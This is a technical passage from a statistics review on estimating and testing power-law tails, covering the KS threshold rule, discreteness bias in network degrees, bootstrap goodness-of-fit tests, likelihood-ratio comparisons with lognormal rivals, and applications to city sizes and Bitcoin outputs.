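Clauset and colleagues left open whether their rule has mathematical guarantees. In *Consistency of the PLFit estimator for power-law data*, Bhattacharya, Chen and colleagues (2020) proved that the estimate converges to the true exponent α as the sample grows, provided that the distribution is continuous and its survival function approaches a power law. The second condition means that, for any fixed x, the ratio of the survival function at tx to its value at t approaches x^(−(α−1)) as t grows.

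The proof is hard because the KS rule uses the same random sample to choose k, the number of values kept, and to estimate the exponent. Mason had shown that the Hill estimator converges if k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero, but his result assumed that k does not depend on the data. Bhattacharya and colleagues extended it to random k and then proved that the KS rule satisfies both conditions. They needed a separate proof for distributions that follow an exact power law above some value, because k/n need not shrink to zero for them. The theorem excludes whole-number data, for which they suggest adding a random number between 0 and 1 to each value. This makes the data continuous and leaves the tail exponent unchanged.

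Convergence in the limit still allows large errors in finite samples. Drees and colleagues measured these errors first on simulated data that follow an exact power law from the lowest value upwards, where the best choice is to keep all the data. The KS rule kept at least 90% of the data in about 60% of samples, but it kept less than 75% in a quarter of samples and less than 50% in 8.4%. D is smaller on average when more data remain, but it fluctuates as k changes, and its minimum sometimes falls at a small k by chance. Larger samples do not fix this, because the distribution of k/n converges to a fixed shape.

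The exponent estimated at the selected threshold has a variance about 88% larger than the estimate from all the data, which is equivalent to losing nearly half of the sample. Large errors are also more common than a normal distribution predicts. The usual 95% interval, α̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, misses the true value in more than 8% of samples, and the 99% interval misses it in more than 2%. Drees and colleagues reduced the 95% interval's miss rate to 4.8% by replacing 1.96/√k with 2.74/√n, where k is the number of observations above the threshold and n is the size of the whole sample. This correction applies only when the entire sample follows the power law, so it is of little use for real data.

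The distribution with a break at 4 is closer to what occurs in practice. In samples of 2,000, the typical error was about 23% larger than with the true threshold. When the transition at the threshold was smooth, the rule tended to set the threshold too low, and the typical error was about 31% larger than with the best fixed k.

Drees and colleagues also simulated networks that grow by preferential attachment. With settings estimated from links between Baidu pages, the rule's typical error was only 6.8% above the minimum, because a wide range of thresholds gave almost equally good estimates. With settings from Facebook wall posts, it was 50% above the minimum. The best choice there was to keep 523 vertices, but the rule kept 1,857 on average.

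Clauset and colleagues recommend a bootstrap to measure the uncertainty in the exponent. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the data with replacement, re-estimates both the threshold and the exponent, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The standard deviation of the resulting exponents includes the variation due to threshold selection, which the formula (α̂ − 1)/√n leaves out. The bootstrap does not remove a bias that all the resamples share.

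### Bias from whole-number steps in networks

Wang studied such a bias in network degrees. The results are simplest in terms of the survival exponent, a = α − 1. The variance is finite when a is above 2.

When degrees are whole numbers, neighbouring values near a threshold of d links differ by a proportion of 1/d. In the network models that Wang analysed, the distribution at degree d also departs from an exact power law by a proportion of about 1/d. Both effects shift the estimate. Random error, by contrast, is proportional to 1/√k. About n · d^(−a) vertices have more than d links, so keeping k vertices corresponds to a threshold near (n/k)^(1/a). The two sources of error are of equal size when

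(k/n)^(1/a) = k^(−1/2), which gives k = n^(2/(a+2)).

Wang proved that the number of vertices the KS rule keeps is of exactly the order n^(2/(a+2)). In a network with a million vertices, this is 10,000 for a = 1, 1,000 for a = 2 and about 250 for a = 3, although the actual number can differ by a constant factor. The estimate converges to the true exponent, but its bias shrinks at the same rate as its random error, so the confidence interval remains centred in the wrong place however large the network is. The KS distance also goes to zero, so a very close fit is not evidence that the interval is correct.

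The effect on confidence intervals can be severe. Wang simulated preferential-attachment networks in which each new vertex adds four links and a is 3. The standard 95% interval contained the true exponent in 51.7% of networks with 10,000 vertices, 53.4% with 100,000 and 57.6% with a million, while its median width fell from 0.745 to 0.321. Coverage can also be too high. When a was 2 or less, with the same four links, the interval contained the true exponent more than 98% of the time, in part because the estimates vary less in a growing network than with independent draws.

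Ties at the threshold add to the problem, because many vertices have the same degree and a search over the number of vertices can stop partway through such a group. Vertices exactly at the threshold contribute ln 1 = 0 to the Hill sum but still count towards k, so including more of them raises the estimated exponent. Including the whole group raises the estimate of a by about a²/d, or about 0.4 when a = 2 and the threshold is d = 10 links. Adding θ/d to the Hill statistic, where θ is the fraction of the tied group that was kept, removes most of this effect.

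Wang checked how much these details matter in 3,440 degree sequences from a public index of networks, which Broido and Clauset had analysed earlier. In 64.9% of them, the choice of where to cut the tied group changed the estimated exponent by more than its nominal standard error. In 9.9%, it moved the estimate across the boundary between finite and infinite variance. Wang also compared the continuous fit with a discrete fit that keeps or discards each tied group as a whole. The two estimates were on opposite sides of the variance boundary in 10.6% of the sequences, and the discrete fit kept a median of 3.7 times as many vertices. These comparisons show how sensitive the exponent is to the fitting method, but not which fit is more accurate, because the true exponents of real networks are unknown.

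Discrete fitting removes the dependence on split ties but not all of the bias. The remaining bias vanishes if the data come from an exact discrete power law, but it persists for degrees produced by preferential attachment, which only approach a power law. In the simplest version of that model, where a is 2 and attachment is proportional to degree, a discrete fit with a threshold of 10 links underestimates a by about 0.13.

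A full correction requires a model of how the network grew. For preferential attachment with a known number of links per new vertex, Wang subtracts the bias and recalculates the interval to account for threshold selection. This raised the interval's coverage at a = 3 and a million vertices from 57.6% to 92.3%. The corrected exponents also reduced the mean squared error by 27.6% in predictions of how many links must survive random removal for a tenth of the vertices to stay connected. In a second type of random network, the correction helped when its assumptions held, but made the predictions worse under two of three altered versions of the model. For networks of unknown origin, Wang recommends reporting the threshold, the number of vertices kept, the fraction of the tied group kept, and the ratio √k/d. A ratio above 1 means the whole-number steps are larger than the nominal random error,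 which was true of 38% of the sequences.

### Extreme-value estimators

Extreme-value statistics offers an alternative that does not assume a power law in the tail. Above a high threshold u, the excess of a value over u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution for a wide range of underlying distributions:

P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ and the shape ξ are both free parameters. If ξ is positive, the tail behaves like a power law with α = 1 + 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes an exponential, and if ξ is negative, the distribution has an upper limit. A pure power law is the special case σ = ξu. The density C · (x + c)^(−α) has no true power-law threshold, but it fits the formula exactly above any threshold the analyst picks.

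The second parameter also keeps the estimate the same when a constant is added to every value and to the threshold. The Hill estimate changes: adding 1 to the ten values in the earlier example and to their threshold moves α̂ from 1.75 to 2.03, although the distribution has the same shape. Adding 1 to counts so that zeros can appear on a logarithmic axis changes the fitted exponent in the same way.

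Belzile and Davison compared the methods on 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua. As they lowered the threshold, the Hill-based estimate of the rainfall expected once in a century rose steadily, while the estimate from the generalised Pareto distribution stayed roughly constant. Other estimators of ξ, such as the moment estimator of Dekkers and de Haan, also allow for tails that are not power laws. Network scientists have applied methods from this literature to degree distributions.

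The generalised Pareto fit is more flexible than the Hill estimator but less precise. The standard error of ξ is (1 + ξ)/√k for the generalised Pareto fit and ξ/√k for the Hill estimator. At α = 2.5 the first is 2.5 times the second, so the generalised Pareto fit needs about six times as many tail values for the same precision. The analyst must still choose a threshold, and Belzile and Davison note that published analyses often ignore the uncertainty in that choice.

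## Testing whether the power law fits at all

Maximum likelihood and the KS rule find the best-fitting power law, but its KS distance D from the data may still be large. *powerlaw* (Alstott, Bullmore and Plenz, 2013) fits a power law to the number of customers affected by American blackouts between 1984 and 2002. With the threshold set at 1,000 customers, the best exponent was 1.22 and D was 0.376, meaning the fitted and observed cumulative distributions differed by up to 38 percentage points. The KS rule chose a threshold of 230,000 customers, which gave an exponent of 2.27 and a D of 0.061.

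The fit with D = 0.376 is plainly bad, but D = 0.061 is harder to judge, because even a sample from an exact power law departs from its fitted curve by chance. A goodness-of-fit test compares the observed D with the distances that samples drawn from a power law would produce.

### Why the standard tables do not apply

Clauset and colleagues point out that the textbook critical values for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test apply only if the analyst fixes the whole distribution, including every parameter, in advance. In that case, D exceeds about 1.36/√n in only 5% of samples of n values drawn from it. Estimating the exponent from the same data brings the curve closer to the data and makes D smaller, so the textbook critical values are too large.

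Statisticians know the size of this effect when the threshold is fixed. Taking logarithms turns the power law into an exponential distribution without changing D, so we can use the tables for an exponential distribution with an estimated mean. These give a 5% critical value of about 1.09/√n, which for 50 values is 0.15, compared with 0.19 in the textbook table. True power-law data exceed the textbook value in fewer than 1% of samples, so a 5% test based on the textbook table is much more lenient than intended and lets more poor fits pass.

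Choosing the threshold to minimise D reduces D further, by an amount that depends on the data below the threshold. No general table covers this case, so the analyst has to simulate the distribution of D.

### The bootstrap test

Clauset and colleagues use a semiparametric bootstrap, which takes the synthetic data above the threshold from a formula and the rest from the observations:

1. Estimate the threshold and α from the n observed values, and record D. Count the values at or above the threshold, n_tail.
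2. Build a synthetic data set of n values. For each value, draw from the fitted power law with probability n_tail/n. Otherwise, copy a randomly chosen observed value from below the threshold.
3. Fit the synthetic set from scratch, with a new threshold and a new exponent, and calculate its KS distance from its own fitted power law.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of synthetic sets whose distance is larger than the observed D.

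For continuous data, if u is a uniform random number between 0 and 1, then x = x_min · u^(−1/(α−1)) is a draw from the power law. This works because the chance that x exceeds any given value matches the survival function. With α = 2.5, u = 0.1 gives a value 4.6 times x_min.

The refitting in step 3 is essential because the observed D is the smallest that a search over thresholds could find. Without the same search on each synthetic set, the synthetic distances would be too large and the p-value too high. The synthetic sets also need realistic values below the threshold fitted to the data, because the search may pick a lower one.

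For the blackouts, 59 of the 211 values lie at or above the threshold, so each synthetic value has a 28% chance of coming from the power law. Clauset and colleagues obtained p = 0.62, meaning 62% of the synthetic sets lay further from their fitted power laws than the real data did. A D of 0.061 is therefore not unusual for a sample of this size.

The p-value is estimated from B synthetic data sets, so it has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/B). This error is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 1/(2√B). To keep it at or below ε for any p, the analyst needs at least 1/(4ε²) sets, or 2,500 for ε = 0.01. Clauset and colleagues used between 1,000 and 10,000.

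They reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. Many researchers use 0.05 in other tests, but a higher threshold is stricter here because the researcher usually hopes to keep the power law. The drawback is that the test wrongly rejects about one true power law in ten.

### What a large p-value means

A p-value of 0.62 means only that the test found no departure from the power law larger than chance would explain, not that the power law has a 62% chance of being true. Another distribution may fit as well or better, and checking this requires a separate comparison. The test may also miss a departure in a small sample that it would detect in a larger one.

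The KS distance is insensitive to differences at the largest values, because both cumulative curves approach the same limit there and the gap between them stays small whatever the shape of the extreme tail. Clauset and colleagues tested solar-flare data with 1,711 values above the threshold and found a p-value of 1.00 for the power law, yet a power law with cutoff fits the data clearly better. If a cutoff removed the largest 17 flares from such a sample, the cumulative curve would move by only about 0.01, which is below the textbook 5% critical value of 0.033 for 1,711 observations.

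### Small and large samples

The test detects much smaller deviations in larger samples. Its 5% critical value for a fully specified model is 1.36/√n, which is 0.19 for 50 observations and 0.005 for 65,536, about the number of latents in the largest dictionary that Peter and Søgaard measured. If the claimed power law has α = 2.5, the true exponent would have to be about 3.5 for the two survival functions to differ by 0.19 at any point, but only 2.52 for them to differ by 0.005. The critical values are lower when the analyst estimates the parameters, but they shrink with sample size in the same way. In each case, n counts only the values above the threshold.

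Almost any data can look like a power law when the sample is very small. An example in the Python documentation of igraph, a network analysis library, fits a power law to the integers 1 to 6. The function chooses a threshold of 3, which leaves four values, and reports an exponent of 2.42, a D of 0.21 and a p-value of 0.993. The textbook formula gives nearly the same p-value for that D and four values, so the function appears to have used it instead of a simulation.

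Clauset and colleagues also ran the test on samples of various sizes from the power law, lognormal and exponential distributions, whose plots had all looked straight at 100 values. With 100 values or fewer, the average p-value was above 0.1 for all three. As the samples grew, it stayed above 0.1 for the power law and fell towards zero for the other two. A higher threshold leaves a smaller share of the data in the tail, so the test needs a larger total sample to reject a power law when the data come from a lognormal or an exponential.

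Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, applied the test to more than 150 cyber incidents from insurance claims, measured by the number of victims. They obtained α = 1.74 and p = 0.524. When they resampled the incidents 10,000 times, the p-value averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.24, so a slightly different set of incidents could have given almost any result from near-rejection to easy acceptance. They also could not distinguish the power law from a lognormal or a power law with cutoff. They nevertheless used the pure power law to estimate how often an incident 100 times larger than the largest in the claims would occur. The average estimate was once in 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years.

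Very large samples have the opposite problem. *Mind the Gap* (D'Antonio, Mai and Vandierendonck, 2026) tested the edge weights of 17 graphs, such as the lengths of road segments and the similarity scores between proteins. The largest graph has 42 billion edges. With 2,500 synthetic data sets for each graph, only the road networks of Africa (p = 0.73) and South America (p = 0.98) passed. In both, the tail contained about 0.009% of the edges, roughly 4,200 road segments for Africa and 2,800 for South America.

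The closest fit, to the road network of the whole planet, failed the test because that network's tail holds roughly 100,000 segments. Its D was 0.005, compared with 0.011 for Africa, which passed. Of the distributions that D'Antonio and colleagues compared, the power law still described the planet's longest roads best. For the four protein graphs, D was between 0.020 and 0.036 and a lognormal fitted better. A p-value near zero can therefore accompany a useful approximation or a poor one, and readers need D and the tail size to tell which.

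Alstott and colleagues conclude that comparing how well different distributions fit is usually more useful than the bootstrap. Real data contain noise and imperfections, so with enough observations every theoretical distribution fails the test, and a power law may pass only because the sample is small. In their view, researchers need to know whether a power law is the best available description of the data, not whether it is exactly true.

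However, the better of two distributions in a comparison may still fit badly. In the 2009 paper by Clauset and colleagues, the power law did better than its rivals on the sizes of web downloads and on the wealth of the richest Americans, but the bootstrap test rejected it for both.

### The 24 data sets of 2009

Clauset and colleagues applied the test to 24 data sets that researchers had described as power laws. Seventeen passed and seven failed. The table groups them by the number of values above the threshold, with p-values in brackets.

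| Values in the tail | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | religious followers (0.42), blackouts (0.62), bird sightings (0.55), war deaths (0.20) | none |
| 100 to 1,000 | book sales (0.66), email address books (0.16), protein links (0.31), mammal species per genus (0.10), surnames (0.20), deaths in terrorist attacks (0.68), city populations (0.76), Internet links (0.29), papers by mathematicians (0.90) | wealth (0.00), forest fires (0.05), metabolic links (0.00) |
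| 1,000 to 10,000 | solar flares (1.00), word counts in *Moby Dick* (0.49), citations (0.20) | web download sizes (0.00) |
| More than 10,000 | telephone calls (0.63) | earthquakes (0.00), visits to websites (0.00), links to websites (0.00) |

The four data sets with the fewest observations in their tails all passed, but only one of the four with the most did. Twenty-four data sets are too few to prove that sample size caused this pattern, but it agrees with the simulations. If all 24 followed true power laws, about two or three would fail by chance at the 0.1 limit. Chance probably doesn't explain most of the seven failures, since six of their p-values round to zero.

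Two results depend on the choice of p-value threshold. Forest fires, with a p-value of 0.05, would be borderline under the more common 5% threshold. Species per genus has a rounded p-value of 0.10, and Clauset and colleagues count it as a pass.

Among the large samples, only the telephone calls pass this test. The data cover 51 million customers, and the call counts of the 102,592 who received at least 120 calls in a day are consistent with a power law. Those customers are just 0.2% of the total, though, and a power law with cutoff fits clearly better than the pure power law. After all the comparisons, only the word counts were rated "good".

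Four of the data sets count links in networks. The protein and Internet networks passed the test, with 204 and 770 values in their tails, respectively, while the metabolic network and the links to websites failed, with 748 and 28,986. For the protein network, Clauset and colleagues estimated an exponent of 3.1 ± 0.3, whereas an earlier analysis of the same data had reported 2.44. A power law has a finite variance only if its exponent is above 3, so the new estimate implies a finite variance and the earlier one does not, although the new estimate's uncertainty range includes 3.

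### What the software does

Most packages automate the fit, but they differ in whether and how they test it. The Python package powerlaw searches for the threshold and reports α, its standard error and D. Its command for comparing two distributions returns a p-value for the significance of the difference between the two fits, which does not show whether either fit is good. The package treats data as continuous by default, so analysing link counts or firing counts requires the discrete option.

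*Fitting heavy tailed distributions* (Gillespie, 2014) describes the R package poweRlaw, whose bootstrap_p function runs the goodness-of-fit test. For the word counts in *Moby Dick*, Gillespie obtained p = 0.678, while Clauset and colleagues obtained 0.49 with the same threshold of 7 and almost the same exponent. With 1,000 or more synthetic data sets, random variation would account for a difference of about 0.02 at most.

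Part of the gap may come from how the values below the threshold are generated. The pseudocode in Gillespie's paper fills this range with uniform random numbers instead of resampling the data. Nearly half of the words in the novel occur only once, so the uniform numbers are distributed very differently from the data. As a result, the search probably finds fewer good fits below 7, which would increase the synthetic distances and hence the p-value. The pseudocode also counts the synthetic sets whose distance is smaller than that of the data, which gives 1 − p and seems to be a misprint. According to the change log of poweRlaw, the developers corrected an error in the p-value from bootstrap_p in April 2016, so p-values from older versions are worth recalculating.

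In R, igraph's *fit power law* function returns the exponent, the threshold, the log-likelihood and D. It computes a p-value only if the user asks for one. igraph's *test fit* (2025) does so when it checks the function on the links of a small network, and it fixes the random seed because the simulated p-value varies from run to run. In Python, the test function in agpy resamples the data below the threshold and refits every synthetic set, as the bootstrap requires. Its default of 1,000 sets estimates the p-value to within about 0.016.

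Computing time limits all these tools because each synthetic dataset needs its own threshold search. D'Antonio and colleagues found the standard packages too slow for billions of edge weights. Analyzing a random sample would have thinned out the tail, so they wrote a parallel program that stores how often each distinct weight occurs and tests many thresholds at once.

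## Comparing the power law with lognormal and stretched-exponential rivals

The bootstrap test covers only the power law, so rivals such as the lognormal need a separate comparison. The standard procedure uses a likelihood ratio to determine which of two fitted distributions makes the data more probable. The ratio is simple to calculate but harder to interpret, because a lognormal or stretched exponential with suitable parameters can approximate a power law arbitrarily closely.

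### The log-likelihood ratio and Vuong's p-value

Let p₁ be the density of the fitted power law and p₂ the density of the fitted rival. For each value x_i in the tail, the difference

ℓ_i = ln p₁(x_i) − ln p₂(x_i)

is positive if the power law gives that value the higher density. The log-likelihood ratio R is the sum of the ℓ_i over all n values in the tail. A positive R favours the power law and a negative R favours the rival. The unit is the nat, the unit of natural logarithms. If R is −3, the data are e³, or about 20, times more probable under the rival.

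The analyst keeps the threshold from the power-law fit and rescales the rival's density so that it integrates to 1 above that threshold. Without this step, the rival's likelihood is reduced by the probability it gives to values below the threshold. A lognormal that puts 28% of its probability in the tail of the blackout data, the same share as the data, would lose 1.27 nats of log-likelihood per observation, or 75 nats in total, far more than any real difference between the fits.

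R varies from sample to sample, so its sign may be an accident. Clauset and colleagues judge the sign with a method that Vuong published in 1989. Let σ be the standard deviation of the ℓ_i. If the observations are independent and the two distributions fit equally well on average, R is approximately normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ√n. The normalised ratio is R/(σ√n), and the probability of a ratio at least this far from zero in either direction is

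p = erfc(|R| / (σ√(2n))),

where erfc is the complementary error function. Clauset and colleagues trust the sign of R if p is below 0.1. A small p-value here means that the comparison is conclusive, whereas in the bootstrap test it means that the power law fits badly.

Suppose that a rival gains 0.01 nats per observation on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The size of the normalised ratio is then 0.01n / (0.2√n) = 0.05√n:

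| Values in the tail | Total gain (nats) | Normalised ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| 400 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 1,540 | 15.4 | 1.96 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5.00 | 0.0000006 |

With 40 values the comparison is uninformative, and significance at the 5% level requires about 1,540. A gain half as large would require four times as many values. Sixteen of the 24 data sets that Clauset and colleagues tested have fewer than 1,000 values in the tail, so it is unsurprising that many of their comparisons were inconclusive.

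Vuong's test can clearly favor one model even when that model fits the data poorly. In *The power law in human mobility is a mixture artifact*, Ferres and Gonçalves (2026) used the test to compare two models of the distances travelled by individual phone users in Chile, a lognormal and a power law with cutoff. Before the COVID-19 lockdown, the test favored the lognormal for 49.5% of users and the power law with cutoff for 18.1%, and was inconclusive for the rest. They then tested the fit of each model separately with a bootstrap, using 500 synthetic data sets per user and period. In more than 95% of cases, neither model passed.

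### The power law with cutoff

The power law with cutoff becomes a pure power law when its decay rate λ is zero, so the two models are nested, meaning that one contains the other as a special case. The model with the cutoff always fits at least as well, so R cannot be positive.

Vuong's p-value is not valid for nested models, such as a power law with and without a cutoff. If the data come from a pure power law, the two fitted curves become identical as the sample grows. Each ℓ_i then shrinks to zero, as does σ, so R/σ does not approach a normal distribution. Clauset and colleagues instead compare 2|R| with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of the square of a standard normal variable. For the blackouts, R is −0.38 and p is 0.38, so adding a cutoff does not significantly improve the fit. For the sizes of email address books, R is −1.89 and p is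 0.05.

*Bitcoin UTXO Values Are Heavy-Tailed but Not Power-Law Distributed* (Baquero and Menezes, 2026) points out that this reference distribution is also wrong. Because λ cannot be negative, the pure power law lies at the edge of the permitted range, and in roughly half of all power-law samples the best-fitting λ and R are both exactly zero. When the usual large-sample theory applies, this halves the p-value, which would make it 0.03 for the address books. But the theory depends on the behaviour of x itself, because the slope of the log-likelihood at λ = 0 contains the sample mean. The variance of x is infinite for typical exponents, and for exponents below 2 the mean is infinite too, so the correction is unavailable there.

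### Why the other rivals can hardly lose

Clauset and colleagues treat the lognormal and the stretched exponential as separate families from the power law, for which Vuong's p-value should be valid. But when restricted to values above a threshold, both families contain the power law as a limiting case.

For the lognormal, write y = ln(x / x_min). Expanding the square in the density gives

p(x) ∝ (1/x) · exp(−k·y − t·y²/2), with k = (ln x_min − μ)/σ² and t = 1/σ²,

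where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ln x. The term with t makes the curve bend. If σ goes to infinity while μ goes to minus infinity, so that −μ/σ² stays fixed, t goes to zero and the bend disappears. What remains is (1/x) · (x / x_min)^(−k), a power law with α = 1 + k.

Above the threshold, the survival function of the stretched exponential becomes

P(X ≥ x) = exp(−L · ((x / x_min)^b − 1)), with L = (x_min / c)^b.

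As b approaches zero with the product bL held fixed, (x / x_min)^b − 1 approaches b · ln(x / x_min), and the survival function approaches (x / x_min)^(−bL), which is a power law with α = 1 + bL. One of Baquero and Menezes's fits gave b = 0.044 and L = 14.8, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.65. When they simulated 200 samples from that fit, the estimates of b were typically off by about 6% but those of bL by only 0.5%, so the data determine the slope much more precisely than they determine b.

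So a lognormal or stretched exponential with unrestricted parameters can always match the power law's likelihood or come arbitrarily close to it. A positive R means that the search for the rival's best parameters ended too early, or that the analyst restricted them. The published results for the 24 data sets contain many positive ratios:

| Rival | Rival ahead | Power law ahead | Rival ahead with p < 0.1 | Power law ahead with p < 0.1 |
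|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 21 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Stretched exponential | 10 | 14 | 2 | 9 |
| Exponential | 0 | 24 | 0 | 21 |

Only the exponential is a truly separate family from the power law. The power law fits clearly better than the exponential in 21 cases, which is good evidence that the tails are heavy. The stretched exponential is not truly separate, so the power law's nine clear wins over it should not be possible. For whole-number data, the result depends somewhat on how the analyst converts the rival into a distribution on whole numbers. But five of the nine cases, including book sales and the wealth of the richest Americans, use the continuous formulas, which need no conversion.

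The simulations of Clauset and colleagues also used a restricted lognormal. They drew 1,000 samples of each size from a power law and 1,000 from a lognormal. For the power-law data, the normalised log-likelihood ratio of the power law to the lognormal became more positive as the samples grew. An unrestricted lognormal would have tied with the power law in about half of those samples and fitted slightly better in the rest.

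Baquero and Menezes found this error in their own software. Their program searched for the best μ and σ inside fixed bounds, but the power-law limit lies at infinity. In ten of sixteen fits, the program returned a lognormal with a lower likelihood than the power law. They then searched over k and t, which puts the limit at t = 0, where the search can reach it. Three ratios that had favoured the power law became zero or negative.

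The number of times the power law is "favoured" over a lognormal therefore depends on the bounds the software places on μ and σ. Such bounds can be reasonable. A lognormal with σ = 10 needs μ = −150 to imitate a power law with α = 2.5 above a threshold of 1. The threshold then lies 15 standard deviations above the mean of ln x, so fewer than one value in 10^50 would exceed it, which is implausible for a model of a whole data set. If the hypothesis is that one lognormal produced both the tail and the values below it, the analyst should restrict μ and σ accordingly, and a comparison that favours the power law can then be fair. The analyst must report the restriction with the result.

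The limit also distorts Vuong's p-value, which assumes that σ does not vanish. Suppose the data come from a power law and the analyst fits the lognormal without restrictions. Let Z measure how far the sample bends downwards by chance, in standard errors. Z is approximately standard normal. If Z is positive, R is approximately −Z²/2 and σ√n is approximately Z, so the normalised ratio is about −Z/2. Vuong's test favours the lognormal at the 0.1 level only if the normalised ratio is −1.645 or lower, which requires Z to be at least 3.29. This happens in about one power-law sample in 2,000, whereas the test's nominal rate is one in 20.

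Vuong's test favours a lognormal far too rarely, so "no significant difference" is weaker support for a power law than it appears. For the bird sightings in the 2009 paper, the normalised ratio was −0.85 and Vuong's p-value was 0.40. If the lognormal fit was unrestricted, Z was about 1.7 and the p-value should have been about 0.045. This second p-value is rough, because the tail has only 66 values and the threshold came from the same data.

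### A test aimed at the lognormal

Del Castillo and Puig found a better test in 1999, and Malevergne, Pisarenko and Sornette (2009), in *Gibrat's law for cities*, applied it to power laws. The test uses the logarithms y_i = ln(x_i / x_min). If x follows a power law, y follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. If x follows a lognormal, y follows the upper part of a normal distribution, whose standard deviation is smaller than its mean. The test statistic is the coefficient of variation

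c = (standard deviation of y) / (mean of y).

A power law gives c close to 1 whatever its exponent, because the exponent only rescales y. A value well below 1 is evidence for a lognormal. The test treats any value above 1 as 1, because a lognormal produces c above 1 only by chance.

Del Castillo and Puig proved that this test is uniformly most powerful among unbiased tests, meaning that it has the best chance of detecting any truncated lognormal among unbiased tests with the same false-alarm rate. A test is unbiased if it is at least as likely to reject the power law when a lognormal is true as when the power law is true. *Testing the Pareto law through a Stein-Laplace characterization* (Bhati, Ebner and Khandelwal, 2026) constructs a test that can detect almost any departure from a power law if the sample is large enough.

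The coefficient of variation, c, is closely related to R. The likelihood of the lognormal rises as t moves away from zero only if c, calculated with n in the denominator of the variance, is below 1. Otherwise the best lognormal is the power law. In large samples from a power law, c varies around 1 with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, and Z in the argument above is approximately (1 − c)√n. The ten values from the earlier example have c = 0.85, but the standard deviation for a sample that small is about 0.3, so 0.85 is too close to 1 to distinguish a lognormal from a power law.

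A c significantly above 1 is also evidence against a power law, although the test against the lognormal doesn't take it into account. Ferres and Gonçalves calculated c at every possible threshold in samples of two million travel distances. It was above 1 for thresholds of about 10 to 30 km and below 1 from 50 to 800 km. A two-sided test rejected the power law at 97 to 98% of thresholds. c crossed 1 at only a few thresholds, which were near the ones that fitting software might choose.

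### The dispute over city sizes

Economists disagreed about the distribution of American city sizes largely because they used different tests. In 2004, Jan Eeckhout reported that the sizes of all cities in the 2000 census follow a lognormal. He used the Lilliefors test, a version of the KS test for a normal distribution with estimated mean and standard deviation. Levy objected in 2009 that the largest 0.6% of cities, which hold more than 23% of the population, depart from the lognormal and look more like a power law. The Lilliefors test, like other KS tests, has little power to detect a departure in so small a share of the data. Levy's chi-squared test of the upper tail rejected the lognormal.

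Eeckhout replied that the largest cities lay within the 95% confidence bands of his lognormal, and that the two distributions have such similar tails that a researcher studying the tail can choose either. Malevergne and colleagues showed that the mathematical part of this reply was wrong, because a lognormal density eventually falls faster than any power law. They also noted that the confidence bands are so wide for the largest cities that the Lilliefors test could not have detected a real departure from the lognormal there.

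They then ran the test based on c at every threshold, with the power law as the null hypothesis. It did not reject the power law for the 1,000 or so largest cities, which hold more than half of the population, but the p-value became very small when they included smaller cities. For the largest cities, the survival exponent was 1.4 ± 0.1. This corresponds to a density exponent of about 2.4, close to the 2.37 that Clauset and colleagues had estimated from the 580 largest. A survival exponent of 1, the value Auerbach proposed, was incompatible with the data at the 5% level unless they kept only about the twenty largest cities.

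Malevergne and colleagues called their results definitive, but a test that accepts a power law cannot rule out a slight bend. With 1,000 values, c varies by about 0.03 by chance. They also compared the data with simulated lognormal samples that had a standard deviation of 1.25. That value may be wrong, because they place the point three standard deviations above the mean of 7.28 at 12.53, which implies a standard deviation of 1.75. The test itself does not use the standard deviation. In their review of earlier work, Baquero and Menezes still describe the extent of the power-law tail as disputed.

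### Information criteria and held-out data

An information criterion subtracts a penalty for each fitted parameter from the log-likelihood. The lognormal, the stretched exponential and the power law with cutoff each have one parameter more than the power law. To be preferred, a rival must therefore beat the power law's log-likelihood by more than 1 nat under the Akaike criterion, and by more than ½ · ln n under the Bayesian criterion, which is 3.5 nats for 1,000 observations. When a power law is true, the Akaike criterion still prefers an unrestricted lognormal in about 8% of samples. The Bayesian criterion makes this error less often but misses more slight departures from a power law.

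Held-out likelihood compares models without a penalty for extra parameters. The analyst fits each model to part of the data and calculates the log-likelihood of the rest. A rival that includes the power law as a special case always fits the first part at least as well, but it tends to predict the rest worse if its extra parameter has only fitted noise. If the two parts are independent, the rival's advantage on the held-out data is usually a fair measure of how much better its shape fits.

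### A calibrated comparison on Bitcoin data

Baquero and Menezes combined simulated comparisons with held-out prediction in their September 2026 study of Bitcoin. The Bitcoin ledger records transactions rather than balances. Each transaction creates amounts of money, called outputs, that later transactions can spend. Baquero and Menezes studied the values of all unspent outputs at eight points between 2012 and 2025, each identified by its block height, the number of blocks of transactions added to the ledger by then. The number of unspent outputs grew from 2.3 million to 169.9 million over this period. They sampled whole transactions because the outputs of one transaction are not independent. The samples contained between 470,000 and 1.3 million outputs.

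In this study, the researchers replace the analysis of balances from their earlier Bitcoin paper. That analysis sorted balances into nine size ranges and did not reject a power law for 2025, a result they now attribute to the coarse ranges. With exact values, the bootstrap test rejected the power law at every block height. At each height, none of the 2,500 synthetic data sets was as far from its fitted power law as the real data. The observed KS distance, between 0.031 and 0.076, was 5 to 11 times the typical synthetic distance at seven heights and 42 times at height 300,000. This last ratio fell to 21 when the synthetic data included the measured dependence within transactions.

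They then compared the power law with its three rivals. The table shows the total gain in log-likelihood on the tail that the KS rule selected and the gain per 1,000 values on held-out transactions.

| Block height and date | Values in tail | Lognormal, total gain | Stretched exponential, total gain | Power law with cutoff, total gain | Lognormal, held-out gain | Power law with cutoff, held-out gain |
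|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (Sept 2012) | 2,743 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 4.1 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| 300,000 (May 2014) | 313,071 | 598 | 688 | 1,460 | +1.7 | +4.5 |
| 400,000 (Feb 2016) | 17,054 | 170 | 194 | 226 | +9.9 | +12.9 |
| 500,000 (Dec 2017) | 5,546 | 21.4 | 24.6 | 45.9 | +3.6 | +3.1 |
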